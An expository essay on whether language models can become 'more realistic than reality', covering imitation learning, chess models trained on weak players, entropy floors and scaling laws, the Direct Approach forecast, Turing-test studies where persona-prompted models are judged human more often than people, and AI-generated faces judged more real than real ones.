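# Can language models become more realistic than the reality they model, and what follows for AI progress curves

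## What "more realistic than reality" could mean

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by studying text that people have written. Because so much of this learning is copying, it is natural to expect AI progress to level off somewhere around the human level. A painter whose canvases already pass for photographs cannot make them more photographic, and by the same reasoning, a model that learns to resemble human text should run out of room to improve as it nears human text.

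The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once put a version of this intuition to Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist. Sutskever granted that, on the surface, a system that learns to predict what people do can seem to "only copy people". But he rejected that conclusion, arguing that a good enough predictor could work out how a person wiser than any real one would behave. To judge between the intuition and his reply, we need to know what a model does when it copies people and what would count as a good copy.

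### How a language model copies text

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives an example with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text by sampling, a computer draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and repeats the process with the longer phrase.

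The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, in which the model processes an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At each position, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word the author wrote. In the toy example, the penalty is 0.82 (using natural logarithms) if the author wrote "all" and 2.53 if the author wrote "that". The procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to reduce the penalty. Pretraining minimises only the average penalty, or cross-entropy loss, which does not depend on whether the text is true or clever. The loss cannot reach zero because people are not fully predictable, and its lowest possible value is called the entropy floor.

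Sampling divides the model's raw score for each word by a number called the temperature, then turns the results into probabilities. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them. At 0.5 the share of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so the model writes "all" nearly every time. Very high temperatures bring the four words closer to being picked equally often. Jurafsky and Martin observe that always taking the likeliest word produces generic, repetitive text, while sampling at temperature 1 produces some weird sentences, because the many rare words, each improbable, add up to a sizeable share of the draws. A model that copied people perfectly would use odd words exactly as often as they do, so the weirdness has to come from errors in the model's probabilities.

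Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to act as demonstrators did, with no signal about whether an action succeeded. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an expert who supplies pairs of a situation and the action taken in it, and a learner that tries to approximate the expert's policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the "expert" is everyone whose writing ended up in the training data. The learner sees only the actions taken, not their probabilities. For example, a driving record shows that a car turned right at a crossroads, but not the driver's 80% chance of doing so, which the learner can recover only from many similar crossroads.

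In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner acts, receives a reward that depends on the result, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. It needs no example to copy, though it may take thousands or millions of trial steps. Commercial language models get both kinds of training. According to the textbook, they are first pretrained, then trained to imitate good responses to instructions, and then trained with reinforcement learning or a similar method to favour the responses that people prefer. The distinction matters because, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note, an imitator is not generally meant to beat its expert. The ceiling argument is the stronger claim that a pure imitator cannot do so.

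### Four senses of "realistic"

Chess is a good way to explore what "a good copy" might mean, because every move is recorded and players have numerical ratings. Ratings run from about 500 for a beginner to 3000 for the top professionals, and a player with a 200-point advantage should score about three points out of four. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models only on games by mediocre players. The games came from Lichess, a free chess site, and were limited to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. Each model learned to predict the next character of the written game record, without being told the rules or shown a board. It saw the result of each game only as a few characters at the end of the record.

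The first sense of realism is fidelity, meaning how closely the distribution of a model's outputs matches the distribution of its training data. The faithful chess model plays each move, in each position, as often as 1000-rated players do. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) similarly defines data as realistic if they are a plausible sample from a given source. What counts as realistic therefore depends on the source: a scanned handwritten digit is realistic as a scanned digit but not as a nature photograph. The distance between two sources can be measured with a divergence, which is zero when the copy is indistinguishable from the original. A divergence can't be negative, so in this sense nothing can be more realistic than reality.

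Chess researchers usually approximate fidelity by move-matching, the share of positions in which a program's preferred move is the one the human played. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report up to 53% for Maia, a family of nine programs, each trained on games between Lichess players at a different rating level. Leela and Stockfish, which aim for the best move, match about 43% and 38%. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Zhang, Jacob and colleagues report 55.7% for a later model, Allie. Even a perfect copy of human play would score well below 100%, because different people play different moves in the same position.

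Move-matching is also a slightly flawed measure of realism, because a less faithful program can score higher. Suppose 60% of players move the knight and 40% the bishop. A program that always moves the knight will match 60% of them, while a program that copies the population exactly, moving the knight 60% of the time and the bishop 40%, will match only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Perceived realism is how often judges take a model's output for the real thing. In the *Turing Tests in Chess* experiment, people played several opponents at a fixed ten seconds a move while thinking aloud, then said whether they had faced a human or a machine. They usually identified full-strength Stockfish as a machine but often took Maia for a person.

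Accuracy is how well the output matches the facts that the data describe, not the data themselves. A game record describes a board, and whether a move is legal is a fact about that board. The Allie team tested this with games made of random legal moves, which reach positions sensible players never would. Allie's first choice was still legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when the king was in check and few legal moves remained. The model had hardly any human habits to copy in such positions, so it had presumably learned something about the rules. Accuracy can also conflict with fidelity. Weak players often misjudge who is winning, and a faithful model of their post-game comments would repeat the misjudgements.

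Finally, skill is how well a model does what the people who produced the data were trying to do. Chess players are trying to win, so a model's skill at chess is its rating.

### How the senses come apart

It is possible to raise one of these measures while lowering another without changing the training data or even the trained model. The easiest way is to change the temperature. The chess model trained on games rated up to 1000 played at around 1500 when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.001, so that it nearly always chose its likeliest move. The model capped at 1300 reached about the same level, but the one capped at 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from, so the gain is not general. Where the gain occurs, it is large, and it comes from giving up fidelity, since no individual player always picks the group's most popular move.

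Choosing the likeliest output at every step can produce a sequence that the real source almost never would. Theis gives the example of a program that simulates a coin very slightly biased towards heads. The most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is a thousand heads, but anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug. When applied to chess moves, the same method happens to produce better chess.

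Maia shows the same split. Its programs also play the move that the network rates most likely, and Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Maia 1100 learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200 but has a rating of about 1600 on real chess platforms, according to *ChessArena* (2025), a test bed for chess play by language models. Its designers could have made it stronger still by adding tree search, the standard technique of exploring possible continuations before choosing a move, but they left it out. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that search made the program worse at predicting people.

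Perceived realism also doesn't follow from playing better or worse. Full-strength Stockfish was recognizable because it played too well, but the same engine at a reduced level did not pass easily for a weaker human, because participants in *Turing Tests in Chess* relatively often called its moves "strange". Perceived realism is also easier to reach than fidelity, since a judge sees one game and not the whole distribution. A program that played the same convincing game every time might fool each opponent once, but anyone who compared a hundred of its games would immediately notice the repetition.

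All of this applies to language models on a much larger scale, but their training data comes from experts, novices and everyone in between. "As good as the data" could therefore mean as good as the average contributor or as good as the best one. Allie handles this problem in chess by taking both players' ratings as input, so a single model can play like a weak club player or a strong one.

### Three shapes of progress

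A claim that progress "must level off" is a claim about the shape of a curve, and three shapes come up again and again.

A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time and never levels off. The best-known example in AI is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a one-hour horizon becomes two hours after seven months and 32 hours after 35 months.

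The second shape is a power law approaching a limit. Multiplying the input, such as the amount of training data, by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the remaining gap. If ten times the data halves the gap, a hundred times the data leaves a quarter of it and a thousand times leaves an eighth. The value is *L* + *a* · *x*^(−*b*), where *L* is the limit, *x* is the input, and *a* and *b* are constants. From the start, each extra unit of input helps less than the one before, and the curve never reaches the limit. The main example is a model's loss approaching the entropy floor.

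An S-curve, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, starts out roughly exponential, slows, and flattens. The standard example, also used in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, is the total number of cases in an epidemic. Growth is rapid while nearly everyone is still healthy, then dwindles as fewer people are left to infect. The inflection point is where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to level out. On a logistic curve, it is at exactly half the final height.

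Early on, an S-curve and an exponential are almost the same. The logistic function is *e*^*x* / (1 + *e*^*x*), and when *x* is well below zero the denominator is close to 1, so the function is close to *e*^*x*. The S-curve is only 2% below the exponential at *x* = −4 and 12% below it at −2, but at the inflection point, *x* = 0, it is half as high. With noisy data the first two gaps are easy to miss. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the same 15 leading models that METR had fitted with an exponential, and put the inflection point in June 2025, already in the past. The paper offered this curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten ranks this curve first among S-curves that people have called too early, because the next model released departed from it.

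The shapes can also combine. According to the blog post, the airspeed record went through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved, hit its limit and gave way to the next. The record can therefore keep rising after one technology levels off, as long as a successor arrives in time. Ge and colleagues propose a similar pattern for AI, in which pretraining is one S-curve and later training in step-by-step reasoning is another.

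To apply the intuition about photographs to the future of AI, we first need to establish in which of the four senses a model can exceed the data it learned from, and which progress curves must flatten as a result.

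## Why a model's likeness to its data has a limit

As the intuition about photographs suggests, fidelity has a hard limit. For language models, this limit is a minimum cross-entropy loss, which follows from a few lines of algebra. It matters for AI progress because loss curves bend as they approach the minimum, and this bend is easy to mistake for a sign that the models have little room left to improve.

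### The lowest possible loss

In the earlier chess position, 60% of players move the knight and 40% the bishop. A model that has learned these proportions exactly has a penalty of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, for each knight move and −ln 0.4, or 0.92, for each bishop move. Its average penalty is 0.67 nats, where a nat is the unit of surprise used with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). A model that gives the knight a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of only 0.11 for a knight move but 2.30 for a bishop move, and averages 0.98. A model that gives each move 0.5 averages 0.69. Both have a higher average penalty than the exact model, even though the first correctly favours the knight, and more strongly.

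To see why this always happens, write *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's. The average penalty is H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p* ln *q*, summed over everything that could come next. Adding and subtracting Σ *p* ln *p* splits it in two:

H(*p*, *q*) = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

The first part, H(*p*) = −Σ *p* ln *p*, is the entropy of the source, 0.67 in the example. The second, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities. It is 0.31 for the model that gives the knight 0.9 and 0.02 for the one that gives it 0.5.

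The divergence cannot be negative. For any positive *x*, ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, so −KL = Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*) is at most Σ *p* (*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p*. This difference is zero because probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only if *q* equals *p* everywhere.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, average the same identity over all the contexts a language model might face. This splits the loss into an irreducible part, which is the entropy of the next token given the text before it, and a reducible part, which is zero only for a perfect model. The irreducible part, called the entropy floor, does not contain *q*, so no change to the model can lower it.

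More context can lower the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that ignores the preceding text and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language. It is perfectly calibrated, since tokens it gives a 5% probability appear 5% of the time, yet it misses nearly everything a reader would know. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the floor into a part that richer context could resolve and a subjective part that neither context nor scale can reduce. A model could predict a doctor's letter better if it had the patient's chart, but the chart would not reveal which of two equally good phrasings the doctor picked.

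### Why loss curves flatten

The usual description of how models approach the floor comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the results with a formula that now carries the name of their best-known model, Chinchilla:

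*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. As *N* and *D* grow, both fractions approach zero and the loss approaches *E*. If only *D* grows, the loss levels off at the higher value *E* + *A*/*N*^α, because a model of fixed size can learn only a limited amount from the data.

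Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted the same formula to 117 models trained on computer programs and got exponents of 0.49 for size and 0.30 for data. With those values, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 29%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 19%. Each term is a power law that approaches a limit, so a plot of the loss drops steeply and then flattens towards a horizontal line, however well the training goes.

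A loss curve flattens when a system learns to copy an unpredictable source, whether or not that source is human language. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. At each step the walk moves to one of roughly 13 neighbours, chosen with equal probability, so even a perfect predictor has a loss of about 2.6 nats. As the models approached this minimum, their loss followed power laws that fitted nearly as well as those for natural language, and sometimes better.

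### How unpredictable English is

Many researchers treat *E* as a measurement of the entropy of natural text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) does. If they are right, *E* should agree with other estimates of that entropy, which go back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

In 1951 Shannon showed people a passage up to a certain point and had them guess the next character, from 26 letters and a space, until they got it right. Suppose a person needs 1, 1, 4, 1 and 2 guesses for five characters in a row. An identical copy of that person could rebuild the passage from the list of counts alone, so the passage can't contain more information than the list does. Shannon concluded that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

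Shannon's upper bound on entropy is more reliable than his lower bound, which holds only if the subject guesses optimally, as Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*. Suppose a source strictly alternates between two symbols and a subject deliberately guesses wrong first every time. The source has zero entropy, but the subject always needs two guesses, so Shannon's formula for the lower bound gives a positive number.

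Later researchers mostly improved the upper bound. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had their subjects bet money on the next character, which gave at most 1.3 bits per character. File compression programs give a lower bound on that maximum: the 2024 winner of the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a billion characters of Wikipedia, implies at most 0.90. Most of the estimates that Liu collects are near 0.8. The Chinchilla fit is the exception, with an *E* of 1.69 nats per token, or about 0.54 bits per character.

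A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, since it equals the entropy plus a nonnegative term. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models on web text from August 2026, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, reached 0.334 nats per byte, or about 0.48 bits per character of English, which is below both Shannon's range and the Chinchilla floor. The texts differ, so no model has gone below the floor for its own text, but a lower loss on ordinary web pages means that the earlier figures were not the entropy of English in general.

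A fitted *E* can miss the true entropy for several reasons, one of which is the fitting itself. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) partially reconstructed the original data and found that the optimiser behind the published constants had stopped too early. The practical advice to double the training tokens whenever the parameters double has held up better than the constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-tested it and found it robust.

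The choice of formula matters even more. The Chinchilla formula gave Luo and colleagues a floor of 0.219 for program code. Farseer, a more flexible formula whose exponents change with model size, fitted the same runs slightly better and put the floor at zero. It also predicted the loss of a larger held-out run to within about 0.1%, while the Chinchilla formula was off by 3%. Luo and colleagues suggest that scaling for code may have no theoretical ceiling. But if the entropy of code were zero, programmers would never have a free choice of variable name. Both floors are more likely to be products of extrapolating from models with at most a few billion parameters.

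The floor also depends on the kind of text. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted *E* is 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, which a language model wrote. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), whose method uses no language model, reports a much smaller difference in the same direction, with 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5.

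Finally, the limit depends on the length of the context. Shannon thought that the entropy per character stopped falling once the reader had seen about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated his guessing game with language models and found that on web text the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. Poetry was less predictable, and its loss did seem to level off. The result leaves open an old conjecture that the entropy per character of long texts shrinks towards zero. A hard limit exists for a given source and amount of context, but nobody knows exactly where it is.

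### What a small drop in loss is worth

In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner illustrated this flattening on Econlib with an example about economics textbooks. Someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen textbooks knows quite a bit of economics. After absorbing 100 more, that person surely doesn't know ten times as much, and probably doesn't know even twice as much. Sumner suspected that language models face the same diminishing returns to data, and cited a Bloomberg report that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had fallen short of expectations.

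The pseudonymous AI writer gwern replied in the comments that Sumner was right but that everyone in the field already knew this. Researchers had measured the diminishing returns in detail and used the resulting power laws to plan their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," gwern wrote. In the fit by Luo and colleagues, for instance, ten times the data only halves the data term. In gwern's view, the rumours about Orion mattered only if the model had done worse than the power law predicted. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before, so a model with ten times GPT-4's compute might well seem disappointing even if it performed as predicted.

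Sumner answered that his scepticism might have been correct for the wrong reason, though he recalled people telling him that more data alone would bring big gains. Gwern suggested that they had probably meant ten times as much data rather than 10% more, and that this much was available, since models had trained on a few million books while Google Books held closer to a few hundred million. The exchange shows that diminishing returns were not an unpleasant surprise, but it doesn't settle how useful a drop in loss from, say, 1.84 to 1.76 is.

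In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed the Direct Approach, a way to translate such numbers into something with a plain meaning. It starts from a judge who reads text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model is producing it. The judge begins at even odds. If a person would write the next token with probability *p* = 0.03 and the model with probability *q* = 0.01, the odds that the writer is a person triple. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the judge can keep a running total of ln(*p*/*q*).

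If a person is writing, the average step in that total is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*). This is the KL divergence again, which equals *L* − *E*. (If the model is writing, the total drifts the other way at a slightly different speed, which Liu treats as the same when the model is a close copy.) A judge who stops at odds of ten to one needs the total to reach ln 10, about 2.30. The expected number of tokens is therefore roughly

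ln 10 / (*L* − *E*)

In any single test the total wanders up and down, so the judge may decide much sooner or later than this.

Real judges don't know the exact probabilities and overlook most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this by multiplying the reading length by a slowdown factor. A poll of the Epoch team's guesses produced a distribution with a median of about 53. Liu inferred a factor between 5 and 14 from an online game in which people tried to tell bots from humans in two-minute chats, and used 10 as a round figure.

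Liu then worked the method through for GPT-4, assuming a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Under the Chinchilla law the gap above the floor shrinks with compute *C* as 1070/*C*^0.154, which gives 0.14 nats per token. An ideal judge would need 2.30/0.14, or about 16 tokens, and a judge ten times slower about 160, the length of a short abstract. Extending the same formula over a wider range, with the Chinchilla floor of 1.69, gives:

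| Training compute (FLOP) | Gap above the floor (nats per token) | Total loss (nats per token) | Tokens an ideal judge needs | Tokens a judge ten times slower needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.62 | 2.31 | 4 | 37 |
| 10^23 | 0.31 | 2.00 | 7 | 75 |
| 10^25 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 15 | 152 |
| 10^27 | 0.074 | 1.76 | 31 | 310 |
| 10^29 | 0.037 | 1.73 | 63 | 629 |

The third column levels off, as if the technology had matured, while the last two columns double at every row and have no upper limit. Between the bottom two rows, the loss improves by only 2%, but the model can write twice as much before a judge detects it. A flat loss curve therefore does not by itself show that a model has stopped improving.

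The lengths are unbounded, but doubling them takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute. If developers multiplied their compute by ten every year, the length would double about every two years, which is exponential growth over time. If they stopped increasing their compute, the length would stop growing, even though no floor had been reached.

The last step of the Direct Approach is to choose how long a model must pass as human to count as performing at human level, then work backwards to the compute required. For chess, Barnett and Besiroglu suggest that a model is probably about as good as a grandmaster if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell its play from a human grandmaster's, because few games last that long. For transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, their guesses for the required length range from about 3,000 tokens (15th percentile)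 to about 142,000 (85th percentile). The resulting forecast was so wide that it gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used, and they had to correct it for the fact that transformative AI had not arrived.

Liu chose the length of a scientific paper, about 4,000 words, which is 27 times GPT-4's 150. That takes 2 billion times the compute. Assuming GPT-4 cost $10 million, this would cost $2 × 10^16, or 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be a scaled-up GPT and would need something else, such as better data or a better architecture.

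### Whether indistinguishable means competent

All of this assumes that a model nobody can tell from an expert must be as competent as the expert. The argument for this is rather good. If a model were bad at algebra, a judge could catch it making algebra mistakes, so a model that no judge can catch at anything has no weakness left to find. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a model whose long, novel code bases resemble those on GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether the programs run. It is hard to deny that such a model can program.

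The assumption guarantees only as much competence as the source has. A perfect copy of 1000-rated chess players plays at 1000. If a model copies web text perfectly, its ability at science depends on how well it continues the small part of that text that scientists wrote. The judge also has to be able to check what matters. A judge who reads only the finished paper, for example, cannot tell whether anyone ran the experiment.

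A bigger problem is that the loss is an average over tokens, while competence can depend on a few of them. Suppose a model matches human mathematicians exactly, except that at one token in every 1,000, where any mathematician would know how to go on, it gives the right continuation a probability of only 0.001. Each lapse adds ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, to the loss, an average of 0.007 per token. This is one-twentieth of the gap Liu assigns to GPT-4, but a proof of 10,000 tokens would almost certainly fail. Suppose a second model has no such lapses but gives a probability of 0.99 to one of two spellings that people use equally often. This adds an average of 1.6 nats for each such word. If these words make up one in every 100 tokens, the harmless spelling preference adds 0.016 per token, over twice as much as the first model's lapses.

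In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere raises a related worry about models that are nearly indistinguishable most of the time but have occasional clear tells, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated images. He also doubts the slowdown factor, because judges who knew they updated too slowly could update faster. He suspects that real judges sometimes update in the wrong direction. He calls *E* a "dangling parameter" because the only way to get it is to fit the rest of the formula.

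The measurements from 2026 show how strongly the required reading length depends on that parameter. With the central floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, 0.317 nats per byte, an ideal judge would need about 140 characters to identify DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. At the low end of their range, 0.260, the judge would need about 31. The high end equals the model's own loss, so the gap is zero and the model would be undetectable at any length. The formula for the reading length divides by the small gap between the model's loss and the floor. Nobody knows the floor precisely, and modest errors in it produce enormous errors in the forecast.

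Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that competence doesn't require indistinguishability, since a program can play superb Go in a style that no human would use. They therefore present their figure as a soft upper bound on the compute required, and Sempere stresses that it is also conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. The method can also give much higher probabilities than forecasters do when asked directly. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* applied it to estimates from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022. The superforecasters' inputs implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and the experts' inputs implied 65%. Asked directly, the same groups had said 3.75% and 16%.

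Liu's figure has held as an upper bound, but it was extremely loose. By late 2026, AI systems were finding new mathematical results that experts accepted and proof checkers confirmed, at a cost far below 200 years of world output. The forecast estimated the cost of only one route to that ability, copying human writing so closely that a judge could read a whole paper without noticing the difference. Liu's other conclusion, that success would take more than a scaled-up GPT, looks better in hindsight. Developers had added reinforcement learning after pretraining, and it rewards correct results regardless of how closely the model's text resembles human writing.

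## Copies that people judge more real than the originals

Unlike the ideal judge in the Direct Approach, real judges have only a rough and partly wrong idea of how people behave. A copy can therefore seem more real to them than the original, and in several experiments people picked the copy more often than chance would explain.

### A machine that beat people at seeming human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which one is the person. Jones and Bergen (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025) ran this game with 126 psychology students and, separately, 158 online workers. Each judge had five minutes to question a human participant and a program in side-by-side chat windows. A typical game lasted eight messages.

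All but one of the programs were language models, and their instructions mattered a great deal. A minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and added background such as recent news. A longer prompt also described a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang, leaves out full stops and keeps replies very short. The remaining program was ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give the win rates, meaning the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human:

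| Program | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without one, GPT-4o did no better than a chatbot half a century older.

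Judges mostly ignored the subjects Turing had expected them to ask about, such as chess and arithmetic. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited writing style, such as a typo, to explain their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the language models won by making human mistakes rather than by showing knowledge.

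### Why a perfect copy would score 50%

If a model produced every possible conversation with exactly the same probability as the human witnesses, swapping the model and the person would make no difference the judge could observe. The judge would therefore pick each of them half the time, whatever the judge believes. For example, a judge who always picks the ruder witness would pick the model half the time, because the model would be the ruder one half the time.

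A win rate of 73% is as far from the 50% expected of a perfect copy as a win rate of 27%. Reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of games, close to the 77% in which judges correctly identified ELIZA. The conversations therefore contained almost as much evidence for telling GPT-4.5 from a human as for telling ELIZA from one, but with GPT-4.5 the judges usually drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen sampled at temperature 1, so the effect did not come from restricting the model to its most likely words.

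Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine's best possible score is 50%, so a higher one shows that the experimenters made a mistake. This is true only if the judges know what to look for, since such judges can always toss a coin and so need never do worse than chance. Judges who are mistaken about what to look for can do worse than chance even in a well-run experiment.

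Rahimov and colleagues are more persuasive when they criticise the judges' motivation. Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for correct answers, and their judges mistook ELIZA for a person in nearly a quarter of verdicts. Rahimov and colleagues quizzed their participants on the instructions and offered to double their pay if the judge answered correctly. Their judges also compared a person and a model side by side. A language model that had passed a two-minute test with a single chat window failed this test.

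Jones and Bergen point out that real people also differ in how human they seem. If two people played against each other, the more convincing one might win 73% of the time too. The result therefore shows only that GPT-4.5 behaved differently from the group it competed with, not from all humans. The online workers were 39 years old on average, and probably few of them wrote like an introverted teenager. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done just as well if given the persona instructions.

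A score of 50% doesn't prove that a copy is perfect, because judges may overlook real differences or make errors that cancel out. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found errors that cancelled out when they ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. They had expected the model to struggle, since there is much less Finnish than English to train on and spoken Finnish is quite different from written Finnish. The model wrote its own role prompt after reading the description of the experiment given to participants. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

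The judges also gave a provisional verdict after each question, and the researchers sorted these 178 verdicts by the reason behind them. Verdicts based on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong about 20 more times than right. Verdicts based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, were right about 10 more times than wrong, and those based on the known habits of language models about 7 more. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves, and was swayed by a missing comma and the Finnish equivalent of "gonna". The judges would probably have beaten chance if they had ignored style.

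Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) also set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, but only one of their 37 judges mistook the model for the person. They suspect that language models passed in other studies because judges had only five minutes to split between two conversations.

Time is probably not the whole explanation. The Finnish judges took at least half an hour and were still at chance. Jones and Bergen repeated their own test with a fixed 15 minutes and the persona prompt, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%. LLaMa-3.1 had won 65% against online workers in the shorter test, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, though the drop could be chance. The choice of model may matter more. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of its games even when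 judges had just five minutes.

### Faces that look too typical

Researchers cannot measure every cue in a conversation, but they can measure many of the cues in a face one at a time. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White Americans real White faces and White faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. The participants saw one face at a time and said whether it belonged to a real person. They said yes for 66% of the AI faces and 51% of the real ones, whereas a perfect generator would have made the two rates equal. The three faces most often judged real were all AI-generated. The participants who made the most mistakes about AI faces were also the most confident.

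Miller and colleagues call this effect AI hyperrealism and explain it with face-space theory. The theory treats each face as a point in a space with one dimension for each way faces vary, and puts the average face at the centre. Features near the average are the most common in a generator's training data, so it may learn to overproduce them. Its faces would then cluster more tightly around the centre than real ones do.

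A small bias of this kind adds up across features. Suppose a face has 20 independent features, and each has a 5% chance of looking odd. About 64% of real faces will have at least one odd feature. If a generator halves the chance to 2.5%, only about 40% of its faces will have one. Shown one real and one artificial face, a judge who treats any oddity as a sign of fakery, and guesses when both faces or neither has one, will pick the artificial face as real about 62% of the time. Each feature of the artificial faces looks fine by itself, but unrealistically few of the faces have anything odd about them.

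To test the explanation, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that some were artificial. The raters found the AI faces more average, more familiar and more attractive than the real ones, and less memorable. The participants in the first experiment had taken good proportions, familiarity and being easy to forget as signs of a real person, although all three were more typical of the AI faces. They had correctly taken attractiveness and symmetry as signs of a fake, but made no use of averageness. A simple classification program given only the 14 ratings sorted 94% of the faces correctly. People could therefore see nearly all the information they needed but misinterpreted it.

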